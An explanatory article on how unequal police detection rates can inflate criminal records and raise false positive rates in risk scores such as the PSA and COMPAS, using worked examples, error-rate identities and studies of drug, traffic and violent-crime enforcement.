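# How unequal policing can raise false positive rates in criminal risk scores

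## What risk scores, false positive rates and base rates measure

A criminal risk score is a number used to rank people by their predicted chance of rearrest or reoffending, usually based on age and criminal record. Critics argue that unequal policing distorts these scores. If police stop and arrest members of one group more often, those members build up longer records than people in other groups who behave the same way, and longer records raise scores. As a result, more of its members who will not reoffend are labeled high-risk, even when the groups reoffend at the same rate.

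*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) proves a version of the claim that unequal policing can raise false positive rates, though only for a simplified kind of score. Much of the argument over real scores depends on which error rate a writer means, and on whether "reoffend" means committing a crime or getting arrested for one.

### How a record becomes a flag

More than a million defendants a year go through a risk assessment before trial in the United States, according to Pollanen. *National Landscape*, a survey of pretrial tools, found them in at least one county in almost every state. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape* also tracks the use of risk scores in jails and prisons, in parole decisions, and in supervision on probation and parole. Judges sometimes consult the scores at sentencing, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness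 in Criminal Justice* (2026). British courts and prisons have comparable tools, OGRS and OASys. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), these do not take race as an input.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common American pretrial tool, is simple enough to work out by hand. Its score for new arrests runs to 13 points in the tables of Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). Being 22 or younger adds 2 points. The other 11 come from the person's history with the courts:

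- 3 for a charge already pending at the time of arrest
- 2 for an earlier sentence to incarceration
- up to 2 for violent convictions
- up to 2 for recent missed court dates
- 1 for any misdemeanor conviction and 1 for any felony conviction

A score that reaches a set cutoff raises a flag. The PSA has a separate 7-point scale for violence, and 4 points or more raise a "violence flag". For example, a 30-year-old under arrest for a violent offence (2 points) who has one old conviction for a non-violent misdemeanor (1 point) scores 3 and gets no flag. An open charge from an earlier arrest would bring the total to 4 and raise the flag. Each local system writes its own matrix matching scores to release conditions, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* explains, and the judge keeps discretion even when there is a flag.

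The cutoff is a policy choice. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives it by weighing the benefit of preventing a crime against the harm of detaining someone. If the benefit is twice the harm, a court should detain people whose risk is 50 percent or more, and if it is four times the harm, the cutoff falls to 25 percent. Officials can also change a cutoff without changing the score. PATTERN, the risk tool used in US federal prisons, adds up points and sorts people into four risk levels. People in the two lowest levels can earn five extra days a month toward early release. The attorney general changed the cutoffs on PATTERN's general scales in April 2022, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). After that change, the same record could put a prisoner in a different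 level.

### Error rates in a group of 1,000

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people, of whom 400 go on to reoffend.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Do not reoffend | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that reoffends, here 40 percent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, 120 of 600, or 20 percent. Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders who are flagged, 240 of 400, or 60 percent. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, the remaining 40 percent. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, 240 of 360, or two thirds. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 3, so reoffenders are three times as likely as non-reoffenders to be flagged.

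The false positive rate differs from the share of flags that are wrong, though people often confuse the two. In the table they are 20 percent and one third, and for rare outcomes they differ much more. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, checked the PSA's violence flag against 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico court districts. Their counts imply a false positive rate of about 12 percent and a sensitivity of about 28 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.4. Yet 87 percent of the flagged defendants had no new violent case on record. Only about 6 percent of all defendants had one, so even a modest false positive rate produced far more wrong flags than right ones. Pollanen calculates that at a base rate of 3 percent, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time.

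The false positive rate is the chance that someone who will not reoffend is flagged as high risk. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that if every flag adds the same penalty, the average difference in penalty between two groups' non-reoffenders equals that penalty times the gap in their false positive rates. For example, if each flag adds 30 days in custody and the rates are 20 and 30 percent, non-reoffenders in the second group spend three more days in custody on average.

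The rate also depends on who is in the group, so heavier policing can lower it. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin charging people, mostly Black people, with low-level drug crimes, which brings many low-risk defendants into court. Adding 200 such people to the table, none of whom is flagged or reoffends, lowers the false positive rate from 20 percent to 15 percent (120 of 800), although the same 120 people are still wrongly flagged and 200 more have been arrested. A fall in the rate is therefore weak evidence that policing has become fairer.

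### How base rates constrain error rates

Chouldechova ties these measures together in one identity. With p for the base rate, it reads:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

The formula comes from writing the ratio of wrong flags to right flags in two ways. Right flags make up p × sensitivity of the whole group and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × FPR, so the ratio is (1 − p) × FPR / (p × sensitivity). By the definition of predictive value, the ratio is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two equal and solving for FPR gives the formula. For the 1,000 people above, it gives 2/3 × 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.2, which matches the 20 percent already counted. The formula holds regardless of how the tool works or why the groups differ.

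The next table compares that group, now called group A, with three versions of a group B of the same size. Each version of group B has a false positive rate of 30 percent, but for a different reason.

| | Base rate | Sensitivity | PPV | Likelihood ratio | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 60% | 67% | 3 | 20% |
| Group B, higher base rate | 50% | 60% | 67% | 2 | 30% |
| Group B, lower PPV | 40% | 60% | 57% | 2 | 30% |
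| Group B, higher sensitivity | 40% | 90% | 67% | 3 | 30% |

If flags are right equally often in two groups and catch the same share of reoffenders in each, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Better design cannot change this unless it makes the predictions perfect.

One real example is COMPAS, a commercial score whose error rates set off a long public dispute. In the first version of the same paper, Chouldechova (2016) reports base rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The false positive rates were 45 and 23 percent, and the sensitivities were 72 and 52 percent. Under the identity, these figures imply nearly equal predictive values of about 62 and 59 percent. If we start with the white defendants' figures and change only the base rate to 51 percent, the false positive rate rises from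 23 to about 37 percent. Also raising the sensitivity to 72 percent increases the false positive rate to 52 percent, and using the Black defendants' slightly higher predictive value lowers it to 45 percent. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for a good part of the gap in false positive rates, but not all of it.

The claim about policing concerns two groups with equal base rates, so the first bracket of the identity is the same for both. Their false positive rates can therefore differ only if the score's predictive value, its sensitivity or both differ between the groups.

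Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result that uses average scores instead of a cutoff. They set three conditions: a given score means the same chance of the outcome in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They prove that equal base rates suffice by giving everyone the base rate as a score. That score is useless to a judge, so the proof leaves open whether any useful score meets the conditions when base rates are equal.

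The last two rows of the table show different problems. Predictive value depends only on the base rate p and the likelihood ratio, since PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × likelihood ratio. With equal base rates, a lower predictive value in group B therefore means a lower likelihood ratio, so a flag in that group is weaker evidence that the person will reoffend. This is the pattern in Pollanen's model, where extra policing adds only to the records of non-reoffenders. In the higher-sensitivity row, a flag is as strong evidence as in group A, but 540 people are flagged instead of 360, and the extra flags fall on both reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

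A gap of the second kind can arise even when scores are perfectly accurate. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people and a base rate of 40 percent. Everyone in group A has a 40 percent risk, while half of group B has a 10 percent risk and half has a 70 percent risk. A cutoff at 50 percent flags nobody in group A and 500 people in group B, 150 of whom do not reoffend. Group B's false positive rate is therefore 25 percent (150 of the 600 who do not reoffend), while group A's is zero. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude from cases like this that error rates reflect how risk is spread within a group more than the quality of decisions. Their conclusion holds if the risk estimates are sound, but unequal policing is a reason to doubt those estimates, as they accept when they discuss errors in the data.

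### Reoffence and rearrest

So far "reoffend" has meant committing a new crime, whether or not anyone finds out. Courts and researchers rarely know whether that has happened. The PSA counts an arrest during pretrial release as a new crime, including an arrest by citation or summons. PATTERN's general scale counts any return to federal custody or rearrest within three years, except arrests for traffic offences other than drunk driving. Chouldechova says of the COMPAS data that the true outcome of interest is reoffence, "which is not what we observe".

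Many people who offend again are not arrested for it, so they appear in the data as non-reoffenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, counting only crimes that came to police attention. Police also sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, and the data can then record them as reoffenders. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. Surveys of victims and offenders do provide some evidence about crime in whole populations, but researchers cannot use them to identify which defendants in a court's files offended again.

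Each group therefore has a true base rate, the share of people who reoffend, and a recorded base rate, the share who are rearrested. Two groups can have different recorded rates even when their true rates are the same. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people in each group commit one new offence each. If police arrest half of the offenders in group A and three quarters of those in group B, the recorded base rates are 20 and 30 percent, while the true rate is 40 percent in both. An analyst who put the recorded rates into Chouldechova's identity would conclude that a difference in base rates mathematically pushes the groups' error rates apart, even though the groups behave the same way. The 51 and 39 percent from Broward County are also recorded rates, so they cannot show on their own whether the groups differ in conduct or in their chance of arrest.

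From here on, "equal base rates" means equal reoffending, whatever the arrest data show, unless stated otherwise.

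## How unequal enforcement produces unequal criminal records

How much faster criminal records grow in a heavily policed group depends on the detection rate, the chance that an offence leads to the offender's arrest. In most US counties, Black people's estimated detection rate for drug offences and drunk driving is more than twice that of white people. The two rates are much closer for serious violence. For assault and robbery, police arrest a larger share of the white offenders they know about than of the Black offenders they know about.

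### How researchers estimate detection rates

Police files omit offences that nobody noticed, so researchers need an estimate of offending from outside the police. Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, divide the incidents police recorded by an estimate of the offences people committed. They do this separately for Black and white residents of each county, then divide the Black rate by the white rate. A ratio of 2 means a Black person's offence is twice as likely as a white person's to enter police records.

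The source of the second count depends on the offence. For drugs and drunk driving, researchers use the National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH), in which Americans report their own behavior each year. For violence and some property crime, they use the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), in which a sample of households report crimes against them and describe what the offenders looked like. Phones and vehicle trackers measure speeding directly.

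All of these have gaps. People underreport their drug use. Crime victims can describe only offenders they saw, so *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) had to leave out property crimes whose victims could not describe the offender. The NCVS cannot cover murder. Trackers record how fast a car is going, but often not the race of the driver.

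Underreporting of drug use changes the ratio of Black to white detection rates only if it is greater in one group. If both groups admit to half their drug use, the ratio stays the same. If the true detection rates were equal, the ratio would appear to be 2 only if Black respondents admitted to half as large a share of their drug use as white respondents did. Butcher and colleagues cite evidence that Black respondents may underreport more, but they judge the difference too small to explain the gaps they found.

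### Drug offences

Butcher and colleagues measured offending by the number of days on which people reported using marijuana. In about 70 percent of the roughly 2,080 counties with data for 2017 to 2019, the Black detection rate was more than twice the white rate. The results were similar when they counted only incidents that ended in an arrest.

The gap shrinks when conduct is measured by days of buying marijuana in public instead of days of use. Among male users aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, Black respondents bought marijuana on about 10 days a month and white respondents on about 7. Black respondents were also more likely to have bought it in public (35 versus 20 percent) and from a stranger (30 versus 16 percent). With the public-buying measure, the share of counties with a ratio above 2 fell to 28 percent. In 18 percent of counties the ratio was below 0.8, meaning that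 white people had the higher rate.

A test of whether officers treat similar behavior alike should compare people who buy in similar places. For criminal records, the larger gap is the relevant one, because possession is as illegal at home as on the street and a risk score contains no information about where an offence took place. Visibility does not seem to explain the whole gap, since the ratio was about 3.5 for incidents on the street and still 2.5 for incidents inside homes.

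Researchers have argued over the same question in Seattle. *Race, Drugs, and Policing* (Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, 2006) found that 64 percent of the people arrested there for delivering drugs were Black. It traced the disparity to the police's focus on crack cocaine, outdoor drug markets and racially mixed parts of the city, and concluded that neither crime rates nor calls from the public explained these priorities. Beckett's later report, *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, found that Black people accounted for 8 percent of residents and a minority of drug sellers, but 67 percent of delivery arrests in 2005 and 2006.

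No survey directly counts a city's drug sellers, so these findings rest on indirect evidence. An earlier report with the same title, *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (2004), combined a household survey, death records, emergency department data and interviews at a needle exchange. Critics replied that police had sent officers to high-crime areas for reasons unrelated to race, which brought them into contact with more minority residents. A study summarised in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Michael Smith* also tied the disparities more to location than to race or police bias. The two sides disagree about why police made these arrests and whether they were justified, but a drug conviction adds the same points to a risk score in either case.

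Drug arrests can also change quickly with policy. Seattle passed a new drug ordinance in 2023. The Urbanist reports that drug arrests there rose 47 percent between 2024 and 2025, while referrals to a diversion program fell 30 percent. Drug use is unlikely to have grown that much in a year.

### Drunk driving and speeding

The racial gap in detection rates for drunk driving is much like the one for marijuana. Butcher and colleagues found that the Black detection rate for drunk driving was more than twice the white rate in 73 percent of counties with data. The same was true for public drunkenness in 62 percent. They could not tell how much of these gaps came from police decisions and how much from offences committed in more visible places.

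Speeding offers a better test because researchers can measure it without relying on self-reports. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) compared nearly 800,000 speeding stops in ten US cities with tracking data from about 25 million trips. The share of driving time spent well over the limit was almost unrelated to the racial makeup of a police beat. Yet after adjustment for driving behavior, a beat where 75 percent of residents were not white had about 20 percent more speeding stops than a beat where 75 percent were white.

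Cities differ widely from that average. The study's coefficients imply that the mostly non-white beat would have nearly three times as many stops in Mesa, Arizona, but about 45 percent fewer in Houston. This is partly because police concentrate on a few places. In each city, areas with 10 percent of the population accounted for 56 to 76 percent of speeding stops, so where police park a few patrol cars can determine which group gets most of the tickets.

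Cai and colleagues had no data on the race of the drivers they tracked, so they could compare places but not drivers of different races. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) compared individual drivers on the Lyft platform in Florida. Police were 33 percent more likely to cite minority drivers for speeding than white drivers, and minority drivers' fines were 34 percent higher, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). The researchers found no discernible difference in how the two groups drove.

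They also found no racial difference in reoffending, although earlier research commonly reports higher recidivism among minorities. A Cato Institute summary (2023) concludes that recidivism figures reflect the amount of policing as well as reoffending. Lyft drivers are an unusual group, however, and the Becker Friedman Institute cautions that the results may not generalise beyond them.

Speed cameras provide another comparison because no officer chooses whom to stop. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) found that speed-camera tickets in Chicago matched the racial mix of drivers on a road better than police stops did.

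An ordinary speeding ticket often adds nothing to a risk score. The PSA, for example, ignores civil traffic violations and counts only offences that can carry a jail sentence. But the stop can still affect the score if it leads to a drug charge. Most recorded marijuana incidents involve possession, which police usually discover through a search, and some of those searches begin with a traffic stop. Butcher and colleagues could not find out how many, because the national data do not record what led to a search.

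### Violent crime

Police have less discretion over violent crime than over drug crime, and they usually learn of it from a victim or witness rather than by looking for it. Many researchers therefore treat arrests for violence as the fairest available measure of offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each involving one offender and one victim. The table shows the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest.

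| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73 | 67 |
| Rape | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |

The gaps for robbery and assault run in the opposite direction from those for drugs. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 89 percent of simple assault offenders were Black, and 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57 percent of offenders were Black, and 54 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders, which lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

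Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the rates in such cities may be low because police put less effort into solving less serious violence against Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. Areas with more Black offenders had more officers per resident but no more per violent incident, so a neighborhood with many police can still have few of its assaults solved.

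Heavier policing does not inflate every type of offense on a person's record. Black residents of such a city may have records that overstate their drug offending relative to white people's but understate their violent offending.

Police data leave out crimes nobody reported. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) avoided that problem by comparing national arrest figures with victims' accounts in the NCVS. Victims of rape, robbery and aggravated assault described 36 percent of the offenders as Black and 44 percent as white. Among people arrested for these crimes, 36 percent were Black and 39 percent were white. Neither group's share of arrests differed from its share of offenders by a statistically significant amount. Dividing each group's share of arrests by its share of offenders gives a Black detection rate about 1.1 times the white rate. The ratio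 is 0.9 when only crimes reported to police are counted.

Including simple assault raises the first figure to 1.3, but the figure among reported crimes is still about 1.0. This suggests that the gap for less serious violence comes mainly from which victims call the police rather than from what officers do afterwards, though the arrests still go on offenders' records.

Both studies have weaknesses. Beck's percentages are national, so they could hide local gaps that cancel out. They also depend on what victims saw, and in 14 percent of incidents the victim did not report the offender's race or ethnicity. Hispanic people made up 21 percent of arrests for serious violence but only 12 percent of offenders in reported crimes, perhaps partly because victims did not recognise offenders as Hispanic. Fogliato and colleagues had to count most Hispanic people as white, and their estimate of the effect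 of race changed in size, and sometimes direction, depending on which crimes they included.

One study compared Black and white people who had committed a violent offence together, so the circumstances of the crime were the same for both. The Black offender was slightly more likely to be arrested.

Overall, the evidence supports treating arrests for serious violence as a closer guide to conduct than drug arrests. But Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* that lower-level offences make up the majority of arrests in existing data. The case for unequal detection is stronger for these offences.

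### Which records earn points

An arrest affects a risk score only if the tool counts it or something that follows from it. The PSA has separate scales for new arrests, new violent arrests and missed court dates. The table gives the points that Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research published for each scale.

| Item | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
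| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and age 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court dates in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
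| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Staff convert the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6 and use the third only to set the violence flag. On the new-arrest scale, someone with 0 points scores 1, someone with 3 or 4 points scores 3, and someone with 9 or more scores 6.

The developers drew on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and tested the result on another 500,000, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). They gave more points to items more strongly linked to the outcome each scale predicts. On two of the three scales that outcome is an arrest, so an item can receive points partly because it identifies people whom police watch closely.

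Most of the PSA's record items require a conviction, so an old arrest that didn't lead to one adds no points by itself. The two exceptions are pending charges and missed court dates. A pending charge, the heaviest item on the new-arrest scale, counts before any court has decided whether the person is guilty. A missed court date counts even if the court later dismisses the case, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022). Only people with a court case can miss a court date, so people who are arrested more often have more chances to get these points.

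Under the manual's counting rules, one police encounter can count several times. Staff score convictions by charge, not by case, so if a search leads to both a felony and a misdemeanor conviction, the person gets a point for each on the new-arrest scale. A felony that lawmakers have since reduced to a misdemeanor still scores as a felony, unless a court has expunged or overturned the conviction. A conviction can also lead to probation, where closer supervision exposes violations that would otherwise go unnoticed.

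Many other tools count past arrests directly (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*). Convictions are the better measure in one respect, because courts dismiss some cases in which police had no good reason to make an arrest. But offences that police miss never reach court. Suppose people in groups A and B each commit ten minor offences, police make an arrest for 10 percent of the offences in group A and 20 percent in group B, and half of all arrests lead to a conviction. People in group A would then average half a conviction each, and people in group B would average one.

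| After ten offences | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of arrests | 1 | 2 |
| Average number of convictions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one arrest | 65% | 89% |
| Chance of at least one conviction | 40% | 65% |

Group B has twice as many arrests and twice as many convictions per person. Using convictions instead of arrests narrows the gap only if courts convict in a smaller share of group B's arrests. Yes-or-no items like those in the PSA limit the effect of unequal enforcement on people with long records, since a second misdemeanor conviction adds no points for prior misdemeanors. They help people with short records less, because a single conviction can change the answer from no to yes.

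### Two people with the same conduct

In a hypothetical case, two 30-year-old men, one from group A and one from group B, have carried small amounts of drugs equally often over the past five years. Police have now arrested each of them for a similar bar fight, which counts as a violent offence.

Police have never searched the man from group A, but they have searched the man from group B twice. The first search, four years ago, led to a misdemeanor conviction and 30 days in jail. The second, three months ago, led to a charge that is still open, and he has missed one court date in that case.

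| Source of points | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest for the fight (both men) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jail sentence | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Open drug charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Missed court date | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, man from group B | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Total, man from group A | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The man from group A scores 1 out of 6 for both missed court dates and new arrests, and he gets no violence flag. The man from group B scores 4 for missed court dates and 5 for new arrests, and he gets the flag. All the points that separate the two men come from drug possession, even though the flag is for violence. The man from group B was responsible for missing his court date, but the man from group A never had one to miss.

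Suppose the courts had dismissed both drug cases. The man from group B would keep only the points for the missed court date. His scores would fall to 3 and 2, and the flag would disappear. A tool that uses arrests would still count two arrests.

Real differences are usually smaller than in this example, because most people in a heavily policed group do not have two extra cases. Zilka and colleagues estimate that unequal detection widens the average gap between Black and white people's scores on the tools they studied.

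### Charges that did not lead to conviction

Police also influence a score through the charges they choose for the current arrest. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, studied this in San Francisco, which ran a pilot of the PSA from mid-2016 to mid-2017. "Overbooking" means booking someone into jail on more serious charges than the facts support. The district attorney usually took about 48 hours to decide which charges to file, but staff produced the PSA report within 24 hours, so the report relied on the charges police had chosen.

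The booking charges did not affect the scores for missed court dates and new arrests, but a violent charge added points toward the violence flag. Certain serious charges, such as robbery, led automatically to "Release Not Recommended", the strictest of four recommendations. So did a violent charge combined with a violence flag. Some other charges raised the recommendation by one level.

The researchers matched 1,916 assessments to court records and analysed the 88 percent in which the courts had resolved every charge. They then recalculated each assessment using only the charges from that arrest that ended in a conviction.

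| | All booking charges | Conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic strictest recommendation | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Charges or flag that raise the recommendation one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Average recommendation (1 to 4) | 3.0 | 2.5 |

In 27.4 percent of cases, charges that did not lead to a conviction had made the recommendation stricter.

That figure measures unjustified charges only indirectly. Some people may have committed an offence that prosecutors could not prove, and others pleaded guilty in a different case as part of a deal covering both. These cases make overbooking look more common than it was. But an inflated charge can become the starting point for plea bargaining, and people jailed before trial are more likely to plead guilty. Some unwarranted charges therefore probably ended in convictions, and the study counted those charges as justified.

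Some of the rules have changed since the pilot. Newer versions of the PSA leave the charge-based increases to local guidance, though San Francisco was still using the older version when the study came out. Under the 2022 manual, staff should also update the PSA if a charge changes from violent to nonviolent. This helps the defendant only if staff make the correction before the judge decides.

Charges that did not lead to conviction added a violence flag for 14.5 percent of Black defendants and 8.2 percent of others. They automatically triggered the strictest recommendation for 24.5 percent of Black defendants and 18.1 percent of others. But the final recommendation became stricter for almost the same share of each group, 27.2 percent of Black defendants and 27.5 percent of others.

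The reason is that more Black defendants already had one of the two strictest recommendations before anyone considered the booking charges, because of their scores for missed court dates and new arrests. For many of them, an extra charge could not make the recommendation stricter. Lum and colleagues warn that if a court changed its rules so that fewer people started with those recommendations, the racial gap in unsupported charges could appear in final recommendations. Judges in San Francisco could also see the flags and automatic exclusions on the form, so these may have influenced decisions even where the recommendation stayed the same.

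## Why groups that reoffend equally can have unequal false positive rates

If two groups behave identically but police detect a larger share of one group's offences, the gap in false positive rates can be several times larger than the gap in detection rates. Whether a different cutoff can fix this depends on what the extra arrests record.

### A worked example

Groups A and B have the same pattern of offending. In each group, 30 percent of people will reoffend. Those who will reoffend have committed six offences in the past on average, and those who will not have committed two. Individuals vary around these averages according to a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events that happen independently at a steady rate. Among people who will not reoffend, 14 percent have committed no past offences, 27 percent have committed one, 27 percent two, and 32 percent three or more.

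Police arrest the offender for 25 percent of offences committed by group A and 50 percent of those committed by group B. Both figures fall within the range of arrest rates that Fogliato and colleagues found for violent crimes. The score is the number of arrests on a person's record, and anyone with three or more is flagged.

If police detect each offence independently, recorded arrests also follow a Poisson distribution. Its average is the average number of offences times the detection rate. People who will not reoffend therefore average 0.5 arrests in group A and 1 in group B. People who will reoffend average 1.5 arrests in group A and 3 in group B.

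For an average of λ arrests, the chance of having three or more is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

For non-reoffenders in group A, this is 1 − 0.6065 × 1.625, or 1.4 percent. In group B it is 1 − 0.3679 × 2.5, or 8.0 percent. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among 300 reoffenders | 57 | 173 |
| Flags among 700 non-reoffenders | 10 | 56 |
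| False positive rate | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Sensitivity | 19% | 58% |
| Positive predictive value | 85% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio | 13.3 | 7.2 |

A non-reoffender in group B is 5.6 times as likely to be flagged as one in group A, though the two groups have behaved the same way. Only people with at least three past offences can reach the cutoff, and they make up 32 percent of non-reoffenders in each group. Among these non-reoffenders, the score flags about 1 in 22 in group A and 1 in 4 in group B.

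Because the base rates are equal, the ratio of the groups' false positive rates is, by Chouldechova's identity, the product of two other ratios. Group B has 3.0 times the sensitivity and 1.85 times as many false positives per true positive, so its false positive rate is 5.6 times as high.

The detection rates matter less than the average number of arrests that result. If people commit 50 minor drug offences on average and police detect 1 percent of them, the records look the same as when people commit two offences on average and police detect 25 percent, because both cases average half an arrest per person.

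### Why doubling detection more than doubles false positives

A person reaches the cutoff only if police detect at least three offences. If someone has exactly three past offences, police must detect all of them. The chance is 0.25³, or 1.6 percent, in group A and 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, in group B, which is eight times as high. People with longer histories can reach three arrests in more ways, so the ratio is lower for them. With five past offences, the chance is 10 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. Across all non-reoffenders, the ratio is 5.6.

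A lower cutoff requires fewer detections, so the ratio shrinks.

| Arrests needed for a flag | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 63% | 1.6 | 24 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 26.4% | 2.9 | 17 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 8.0% | 5.6 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 10.8 | 2 |

Raising the cutoff by one arrest roughly doubles the ratio between the groups' false positive rates but shrinks the difference between them. A higher cutoff can therefore look less fair by the ratio even though it looks fairer by the difference. The difference determines the extra burden on an average non-reoffender in group B. If each flag leads to 30 days in custody, that burden is about seven days at a cutoff of one arrest and about two days at a cutoff of three.

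*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to systems that flag anyone who matches enough items on a long list of suspicious attributes. In one example, two neighborhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and the system checks 100 attributes. Each attribute has a 0.5 percent chance of matching a resident of the first neighborhood and a 2 percent chance in the second, so residents average 0.5 matches in the first and 2 in the second. At a cutoff of three matches, the system wrongly flags about 1,400 people in the first neighborhood and 32,300 in the second. The chance of each match is four times as high in the second neighborhood, but the number of false alerts is about 23 times as high. In the worked example, group B would have the same 32 percent false positive rate if police detected every offence.

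Pollanen also shows that more heavily watched groups reach a fixed cutoff sooner as data accumulate. In the worked example, if people's histories are twice as long at the same rate of offending, the false positive rates rise to 8 percent in group A and 32 percent in group B. If the histories are four times as long, the rates are 32 and 76 percent. Between the original histories and the longest ones, the ratio of group B's rate to group A's falls from 5.6 to 2.4, while the difference grows from 7 to 44 percentage points. A score that counts every arrest since youth could therefore produce very different false positive rates for older people in the two groups, even if the gap among young people is small.

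Policing also varies within groups. Suppose group B's 50 percent detection rate is the average of a 25 percent rate in one neighborhood and a 75 percent rate in another of equal size. The group's false positive rate would then rise from 8.0 to 10.3 percent, and 93 percent of its wrong flags would go to people in the more heavily policed neighborhood. This supports Pollanen's suggestion that variation within a group can make the disparity worse.

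Variation in conduct has a more mixed effect. Suppose that half the non-reoffenders in each group average one past offence and the other half average three, and that the detection rates are the original ones. The false positive rates are then 2.1 and 10.3 percent, so the difference is larger than before, but the ratio falls to 4.8.

### When extra arrests record real offences

Every arrest in the worked example is for an offence the person committed, so heavier policing makes group B's records more complete and more useful for predicting who will reoffend.

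Suppose a court deleted each arrest in group B's records with probability one half. The remaining records would have the same distribution as group A's, so the court could make predictions for group B that were as accurate as those for group A. It can make more accurate predictions for group B by keeping all the arrests.

A cutoff of four arrests in group B gives a false positive rate of 1.9 percent and a sensitivity of 35 percent. The cutoff of three in group A gives a false positive rate of 1.4 percent and a sensitivity of 19 percent. To match group A's false positive rate exactly, a court could flag everyone in group B with five or more arrests and a random 70 percent of those with four. No court would choose people by lottery, but with the false positive rates equal, 30 percent of reoffenders in group B would be flagged, compared with 19 percent in group A.

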